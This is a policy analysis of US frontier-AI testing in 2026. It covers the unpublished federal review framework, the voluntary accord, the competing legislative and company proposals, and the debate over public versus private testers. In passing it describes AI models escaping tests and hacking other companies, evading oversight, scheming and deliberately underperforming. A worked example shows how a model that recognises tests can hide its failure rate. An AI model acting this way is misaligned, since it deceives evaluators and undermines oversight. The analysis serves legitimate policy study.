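The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which comes before the public release. A company planning to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October would open it to the government on 1 September at the earliest. The order sets no minimum period for the government's review, and no minimum gap between the release to partners and the public release.

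The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, although CAISI could still test it if the developer had an agreement. The order does not name CAISI and gives its parent department only a consulting role, through NIST, even though Lutnick had designated CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

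A designation is also hard to challenge. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and a company that disagreed with the NSA's verdict might never have seen the test. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and rules on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order's wording is somewhat ambiguous. It says the three agencies must "determine the threshold", then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a model, or both. The objection holds if the director does both, and partly holds if the director does only one, since every official with a formal part in the process works for the executive branch.

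### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a framework due by 1 August. The administration met the deadline, and on 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff went through it with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details.

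Most public knowledge of the framework therefore comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework narrows the order's definition of a covered model to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks, without clearly defining either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It excludes open-weight models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. During the 30 days, the models would sit in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. This makes sense for testing, because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get, but it leaves less time to fix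 anything the reviewers find.

Excluding open-weight models is awkward for a scheme about hacking. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A check before release therefore seems more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the benchmark, which the order classifies. If the benchmark were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and the test questions might give attackers useful hints. These reasons don't explain why the government can't publish the procedure, the definition of a covered model or the way it picks trusted partners.

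Smaller companies had a more practical complaint. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported an industry worry that firms not in the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about what volunteering would involve. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relayed critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. By September, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published.

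The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners.

The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part, but it doesn't establish that each has submitted a model or show which releases, if any, the framework has affected. The order doesn't require anyone to announce a designation, a review or a delay, so a model could go through the whole process and be changed as a result without its users knowing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported an expectation that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way. If so, it may have only a modest effect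 on the companies that CAISI was already testing.

### The September accord

The administration added another voluntary layer on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

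Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 3 December the task force agreed deadlines with the six signatories, which now include SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is presumably a response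 to the year's incidents in which models broke out of tests and into other companies' computers.

The accord could produce regular outside audits a year before Illinois's law requires them. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor had not yet checked anything. The auditors will also work for the companies, so the accord does not add to the government's own testing.

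### Is it really voluntary?

Some critics think testing is effectively compulsory. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, argues that secret thresholds combined with a 30-day window amount to a gate. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported similar doubts in July, before officials had finished the framework. The pressure to take part may also be commercial. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), told its clients that participation may become an industry norm. Once the main developers all submit their models, a company that refuses may have to explain itself to customers and investors as well as to officials.

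Others complain that the scheme is not binding. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, who wants Congress to make the reviews mandatory, and Senator Josh Hawley, whose bill would do so. Sexton also objects that developers can withdraw at any time, and says the country would not accept this from makers of cars or medicines.

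This second group is right about the law, since a developer can ignore the framework without breaking a rule or paying a fine. The criticism applies most to open-weight developers, whom the framework does not cover.

The first group has a point about pressure, but most of it comes from outside the testing scheme. Since the June export directive against Anthropic, developers surely know that the government has other ways to take a model off the market. Sexton, who makes both complaints, says that a government veto over which models reach the market "is already the status quo". The veto he describes depends on executive orders, export directives and which officials are paying attention.

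If companies cooperate because they fear that veto, though, the June episode weakens their incentive to do so. Anthropic had been under a testing agreement for almost two years when the directive came. By Sexton's account, the directive came after another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests, not after a systematic evaluation or a finding that the model was riskier than others. A developer can therefore submit its model, pass every test and still lose its foreign customers because another company reports a jailbreak. The most forceful federal action against a frontier model so far also made little use of the government's own testers.

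## What would mandatory federal testing require, and who could stop a release?

Federal testing of frontier models is still voluntary, and a bad result does not in itself let officials hold a model back. Between June and October 2026, two AI companies, an advocacy group, two House members and a senior senator published plans to change at least part of this. The plans cover largely the same dangers and differ mainly in what should happen after a bad result. OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer, Anthropic would let an agency or a court stop the model, and the main House bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend it in an emergency. None of the plans detailed enough to judge would require developers to get official permission before every release, as a licence normally would.

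### The six proposals

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework (2026) eight days later, alongside Amodei's essay.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also dated 2 June. In July they turned its core into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, describes it as the draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the bill, three from each party, and its referral to two House committees.

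Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that found SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, set out its own plan in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October. The framework has no bill text yet, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

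| Proposal | Models or developers | Risks | Who tests | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The most capable models; no threshold given | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; self-improvement | CAISI, plus private assessors that CAISI certifies | CAISI before public release; private assessors periodically |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 FLOP, if the developer has over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that speeds up the others | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Reports every six months and with major releases; outside evaluation "regularly" |
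| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 operations; outside audits for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophes from weapons, unsupervised AI crime or loss of control | Private auditors that CAISI licenses | Developer reports by release; audits separately |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations; outside assessment of safeguards for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Much the same, with cyber weapons added | Private bodies that the Commerce Department licenses | At least every six months |
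| ARI | At least 10^26 FLOP, if the developer spent $100 million on training in the past year | Weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; loss of control | Government examiners, perhaps with private help later | Scheduled reviews during development and use; extra ones for cause |
| Cantwell | Frontier models, including open ones; no threshold reported | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control and escape from tests | Government and third parties | "Continuous" |

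The proposals differ even more over what happens next.

| Proposal | If testing runs late | Who can stop a model | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The developer may release without penalty | Only the developer | No order to appeal against |
| Anthropic | A missing or rushed evaluation is a violation | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Several options, including fast court review |
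| Great American AI Act draft | No effect on release | Nobody, on safety grounds alone | Courts hear cases over fines and compliance |
| FRONTIER Act | No effect on release; fines if the developer hires no assessor or denies access | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing on request; a court once the order is final |
| ARI | Not specified | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | A court must approve any extension; normal appeals follow |
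| Cantwell | Not specified | Undecided | Undecided |

The thresholds determine who gets tested. A start-up with no products, and so almost no revenue, might spend $2 billion a year on research and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic's plan would cover it, because heavy spending is enough. ARI's plan would too, if the start-up spent at least $100 million of that on training. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would only have to file basic reports on new models and incidents, because both of the bill's upper tiers require substantial revenue as well as spending.

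The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which is odd because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. For this reason, Anthropic and ARI both suggest moving to a threshold based on capability.

### Testing without a veto

Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, and give it faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains, then recommend fixes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, since CAISI's job would not be to "approve or block deployments". The developer would also publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

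The law would also set CAISI a time limit for testing. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could go ahead with the release. There is a fair reason for this, since an agency with $15 million a year could otherwise delay a product indefinitely because it was understaffed. But Congress could weaken the test by cutting CAISI's budget, and a developer could use up the time by being slow to provide access. OpenAI does not say how long the time limit should be or, probably more important, whether it would start only once the testers had everything they needed.

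A developer that ignored a bad result would face some bad publicity, and perhaps lawsuits if the model later did harm. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. That would give companies a reason to let CAISI finish its evaluation, but the ban would not cover models that had been evaluated and done badly.

OpenAI argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules and safeguards. That is somewhat at odds with leaving every release decision to the company. OpenAI would presumably answer that CAISI needs expertise before more power, and that Congress can add responsibilities later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, concludes that most of what the scheme needs to work does not exist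 yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

### Anthropic's power to block

In calling for a government power to block releases, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs. Anthropic's framework is more tentative. It offers policymakers a range of options, and suggests that they could start with a lighter version and revisit the choice as models improve. In the fullest version, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

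- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or outside evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas, even with the safeguards on.

So under Anthropic's plan a rushed evaluation is a reason to stop a developer, while under OpenAI's a slow one is a reason to let it proceed. (The two companies have different culprits in mind. OpenAI is worried about a slow government agency, and Anthropic about a developer that gives its evaluator a weekend.)

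The agency could fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the violation. The agency could restrict a model already in use only "in extreme cases". The ordinary ban would therefore apply to the company's next model, and the model that led to the ban might stay on the market.

Anthropic's proposal is looser than the aviation comparison suggests. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would publish a system card, which describes a model's tests, abilities and limits, when they release a significantly more capable model. Every six months they would also publish a broader risk report, which the outside evaluator would review. A model released in March could be in use for four months before an evaluator commented on it in a review of the July report, unless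 the evaluator chose to look sooner.

One of the optional safeguards would let the agency stop a release only on the four listed grounds, not on its own view of the risk. If the developer and the evaluator both considered a model safe, government scientists who disagreed could not stop its release. This would protect companies from an official with a grudge, but it would also rely heavily on the judgment of the evaluator, whom the developer would normally choose.

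### An emergency brake

The Great American AI Act draft gave nobody the power to suspend a dangerous model. It did tell CAISI's director to report to Congress, by January 2028, on any gaps in the director's legal authority. Seven weeks later the sponsors filled the largest gap themselves. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, as follows:

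1. **Warning.** A private assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues the order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time.
3. **Hearing.** The company has 10 days to ask for one. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
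4. **Expiry.** The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
5. **Final order.** This needs a full written finding, lasts 90 days, and is renewable only on a fresh finding.
6. **Court.** The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's transparency rules, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

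Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except to hear a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose a model for 45 days, two and a half times as long as Anthropic's shutdown in June, before a judge considered whether the order was justified. In the meantime, the department that issued the order would hold the hearing.

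The trigger may also be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is not imminent. A Secretary could argue that any model able to give serious help with a pathogen meets this definition from the day it is switched on. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official, and can issue a provisional order before anyone has prepared a technical assessment.

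Section 8 of the bill would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the clause would probably not cover an export order that cited foreign access instead.

ARI would require the government to go to court to keep an emergency order in force. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a judge to extend it. It would remain in force for a fixed period while the court considered the request, and the judge could extend it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This seems the better protection against a mistaken or political order, but a judge would have to weigh difficult technical evidence very quickly, perhaps before anyone outside the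 company understood the problem.

ARI also hopes that officials would rarely need the power. Developers would have to write the conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks, which would have to meet federal minimum standards. If examiners and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer should pause until they had settled it. This is closer to a check before release than anything in the House bill.

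An emergency order would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report "before, or concurrently with" a model's release, so officials might not learn about such a model's risks until the downloads began.

### What senators were considering

Senators discussed a broader power in September. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Negotiators were debating a "duty of care" that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). They also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

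The senators' proposed duty of care would shift the burden to the developer, which would have to show that its precautions were reasonable, whereas in a FRONTIER Act hearing the Secretary has to justify an order. The effect would depend on the bill's wording. In early October, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was still working on an AI bill, and Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, according to Roll Call.

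*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill. The idea of compulsory federal testing predates all six plans. In September 2025, the same two senators introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations within 90 days of enactment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's list of dangers included "scheming behavior".

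### Are the tests ready?

Testing is furthest along for hacking ability. Testers can give a model a realistic copy of a network and see whether it breaks in, and the result is usually clear. The government already has a classified benchmark for this.

Biological tests are less direct, because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Testers instead use questions written by experts, harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and trials that compare novices with and without the model's help. These give useful evidence, but somebody has to judge how closely a harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

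Loss of control is even harder to test for. Testers want to know whether a model would evade oversight if it got the chance, which depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities. They can build situations designed to prompt misbehavior. If the model misbehaves, they have to work out whether it would do the same in ordinary use or was reacting to an artificial set-up. If it behaves well, they may have missed the situations that would lead it to misbehave.

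Automated AI research may be the least settled of the four. Testers can score a model on individual research tasks, but the score does not show how much faster the whole company is progressing. OpenAI says automated AI research could become the defining governance problem of the next decade, but that policymakers "lack reliable ways to measure progress toward it".

ARI proposes measuring the company instead of the model. Each quarter, developers would report how much of their computing power goes to autonomous research and what share of the AI's output a human examines. They would report any major change within four business days. An examiner could check these figures against company records, which makes them more promising than another benchmark. The figures would measure how heavily a company relies on AI to do research, but not whether that reliance is dangerous.

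Testers are scarce too. Anthropic says a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and ARI would start with government examiners for that reason. An aide told Roll Call that weapons tests might need national-security experts, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell wants federal agencies to lead, with help from the National Laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

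Mandatory federal testing would need funding. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft. That is more than the $84 million IFP thought CAISI needed for its full set of tasks. The FRONTIER Act does not include the authorisation.

### What a pass means

A pass means that certain testers, using certain tools for a limited time, did not find a dangerous result. It applies only to the version and set-up they tested. OpenAI would therefore define which later versions need another evaluation, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials demand a new assessment after a substantial change.

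Passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is being tested. Tests often look artificial, with invented companies, unusually tidy files and an easy opportunity to do something wrong. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of similar tests. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

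Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations of a certain kind, and testers run 300 independent trials. Their chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

Now suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. The failure rate in testing drops to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of catching it becomes:

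1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26 per cent

The model is as dangerous to its users as before. Testers would need about 3,000 trials to get back to 95 per cent, and no number of trials would be enough if the model recognised every test.

More realistic tests help, and so does monitoring a model during ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. This favours the continuing checks that ARI and Cantwell propose over a single test before release. A model could also deliberately do badly on hacking and biology tests, but on those tests its results can at least be compared with those of similar models.

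Lawmakers also have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Under both House texts, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If an assessor simply multiplied probability by harm, a model with expected benefits of $20 billion and some chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass whenever that chance was below 2 per cent. Many people would find a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster intolerable, and no existing test could reliably distinguish 1 per cent from 3. The FRONTIER Act does not require this exact calculation, and officials could set stricter minimum requirements by regulation, but they would have to choose a number or find a way to do without one.

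### Models that never leave the company

A test before public release can come too late for some risks. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, when it could speed up AI research, escape from a test or attract thieves. OpenAI accepts that tests triggered by release may not give governments enough visibility. It proposes that certified assessors periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments", but CAISI's compulsory evaluation would still apply only before public release. OpenAI's proposed duty to report safety incidents covers "deployed models", which might leave out an escape by a model still in testing.

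Anthropic's risk reports would cover an internal model if it was substantially riskier than the models its developer offers to customers. Anthropic would keep California's rule that a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so an incident in which a model broke out and hacked another company without hurting anyone would probably count, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it.

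The House bill also applies its private assessments and emergency orders to internal use. It requires large developers to send officials a summary of internal risks every three months or on another agreed schedule. ARI goes further by treating internal use as deployment throughout, with the same standards and examinations. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

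Officials can suspend an internal model only if they know about it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer's assessor would have access to company records and staff and could report a problem at any time. A smaller developer would have no such assessor, so the Secretary would depend on the company's own reports, its annual compliance audit if it was large enough to need one, and anyone who reported a problem.

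## Should a public agency or licensed private bodies do the testing?

If Congress makes testing compulsory, it could build up a federal agency, most obviously CAISI, to test models, or it could license private companies to do the work. Developers would hire these companies, and officials would check that they test properly. Supporters call them independent verification organisations (IVOs). The FRONTIER Act relies on IVOs, and OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, although OpenAI's June blueprint had given CAISI the central role. Much of the disagreement is about whether testers could be pressured, either by politicians if the tester is a government agency or by the developers who hire it if it is private.

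### How the two designs work

If a public agency did the testing, Congress would give CAISI a legal mandate and a proper budget. Developers would hand over their models before release, sometimes with the safeguards off, and CAISI's staff would test them, using classified information where it helped. The staff would either report their findings and let the developer decide whether to release the model, as OpenAI proposed in June, or make that decision themselves. Sexton describes the stronger version as a filter, in which CAISI stops models with unacceptably high risks and lets the rest through.

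The IVO design has more steps. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it would work like this:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes licensing rules within 180 days, including rules on conflicts of interest.
2. A would-be IVO submits a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
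3. Each of the largest developers hires an IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
4. At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the developer's safety framework and safeguards are adequate. The report goes to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
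5. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to check the findings. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice.

An IVO would therefore judge whether the framework was good enough, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do.

Developers would have until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take a client to hire one, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials used the full 180 days to write the rules, developers could put off hiring an IVO until at least the second half of 2028.

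In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that falls somewhere between the two designs. It could vet models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). It would be based on FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Within a week, the US administration was considering a similar plan (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

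### Oversight in exchange for legal protection

The IVO idea grew out of "regulatory markets", a proposal by the scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would set safety outcomes, and licensed private regulators would compete to achieve them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of this. A government commission would license several private regulators. A developer could pick one, meet its standards and submit to an annual audit. In return, the developer would be immune from tort suits (claims for compensation for injury or damage) over customers' misuse of its models. A reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer would lose this immunity. The immunity would also not cover the developer's own use of its models, so victims could still sue if a model escaped an internal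 test and hacked them.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a lax regulator's licence if one of its clients caused serious harm. Every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its protection, which would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators.

Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, and it seems especially blunt in an industry this small. If three of five frontier developers used the same regulator, the commission could punish that regulator only by removing legal protection from most of the industry, which officials might well decide not to do.

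States have begun to try versions of the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their approval would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability. Virginia is studying the model. California's SB 813, which offered developers a liability shield, failed.

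The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the IVO instead. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms would take the job, because one missed danger could bankrupt them. But it fits poorly with the case made by Fathom, the non-profit that has done most to promote IVOs. Its chief executive wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, an IVO that made an honest but disastrous mistake would mainly risk losing its licence.

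### Secrets, staff and speed

The government's clearest advantage is access to classified information. Intelligence agencies may know which weapons a hostile group is trying to build and where it is stuck, which would help testers decide what to ask a model. Sexton expects private companies to find this information harder to get. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, cautions that the government isn't ready either, because the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed for model testing don't exist in usable form.

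Secrecy is also a problem because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They suggest that a small group with security clearances should help testers design better tests, but that the government should not write the tests itself.

Qualified staff are scarce under either design, and most work in the private sector. An IVO could pay more than a government agency, but it would probably recruit from the companies it assessed, and its employees might still own shares in those companies. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell such shares and limiting the proportion who come from the industry.

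Even with IVOs, the government would have to hire its own experts to judge whether each applicant's methods work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the jobs the Under Secretary would have, including licensing IVOs, reviewing the bill's thresholds and collecting incident reports.

Speed is a common argument for IVOs. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing detailed technical standards into law, which lets IVOs change their tests as models change. Congress could give an agency the same freedom, though. Sexton worries more about bureaucracy, since developers release models every few months while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision.

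Some evidence suggests that public testers can move quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). But finding a flaw is probably much quicker than banning a model and defending the ban in court.

### Pressure from the president

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks a federal AI regulator could not be independent. He argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. He raises the same objection to the Treasury's version of the FINRA plan, because the body it would create would report to a Treasury official.

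Gadinis's alternative is a board that would write standards for frontier AI, with auditors to check that developers follow them. His model is the board that sets international accounting standards. It began in 1973 as a committee set up by the accounting profession, and it operated like a club for a quarter of a century. In 2001, under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, it became a board whose members worked full-time and gave up their ties to accounting firms. Securities regulators later gained a veto, but only over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

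This is a good precedent for independence but a poor one for timing, because the accountants took 28 years to get there.

IVOs would be less insulated from politics than they appear. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes their licences, so a White House that disliked an IVO's findings could threaten its business. The Secretary would also decide whether to suspend a model. Still, a written report from an outside assessor would make it harder for an official to ignore a danger or invent one.

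### Pressure from the client

According to AI Frontiers, the main weakness of IVOs is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so an IVO might lose business by being strict.

The small number of developers makes this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. If they shared three IVOs, at least one IVO would have a single client, and losing that client could put it out of business, whereas a large accounting firm can survive losing one difficult client. The FRONTIER Act would stop a developer from hiding an unfavorable report, since the government would get its own copy, but the developer could still hire a different IVO next time unless the licensing rules prevented it.

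The institute therefore suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. This argument is persuasive for the next few years, because private testers would be competing for only five customers, and that competition could just as easily produce more lenient reports as better methods.

Non-profit testers might avoid some of the problem. According to Gadinis, METR, which evaluates frontier models, had a month's access to unreleased models at four labs at once in spring 2026, so one small organisation can cover much of the frontier. But Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that METR receives computing credits from labs it works with, and that testers without a relationship with a lab often can't get full access. A legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help those testers.

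Nguyen and colleagues would not let industry fund the work of deciding what counts as safe, but companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Outside institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the tests.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money. That should work for harms an insurer can afford to pay for, but less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer with a $1 billion policy limit loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion.

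### Boeing, Enron and the rating agencies

An August 2026 op-ed in Fortune supports IVOs by pointing out that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward example because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who act on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

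When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It later made the software more powerful, and key FAA engineers did not know the extent of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly inadequate. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf perceived potential undue pressure.

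An IVO would be a separate company whose staff would not report to a developer, so the comparison is too harsh on IVOs in that respect. But it is also too generous, because the FAA had decades of airworthiness standards and experienced engineers of its own, and AI regulators have much less of either. The FAA is also a public agency that can refuse certification, but that power did not help when its engineers lacked the facts they needed.

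Financial auditing is closer to the IVO design, since companies hire outside firms to check their accounts. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary a job similar to the board's.

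Auditors have thousands of clients and settled accounting rules, but Andersen's collapse still left only four large firms, and regulators have had reason to worry about losing another. With two or three IVOs, revoking a licence could leave a developer with nobody qualified to assess it, so a regulator would find it hard to carry out a threat to revoke one.

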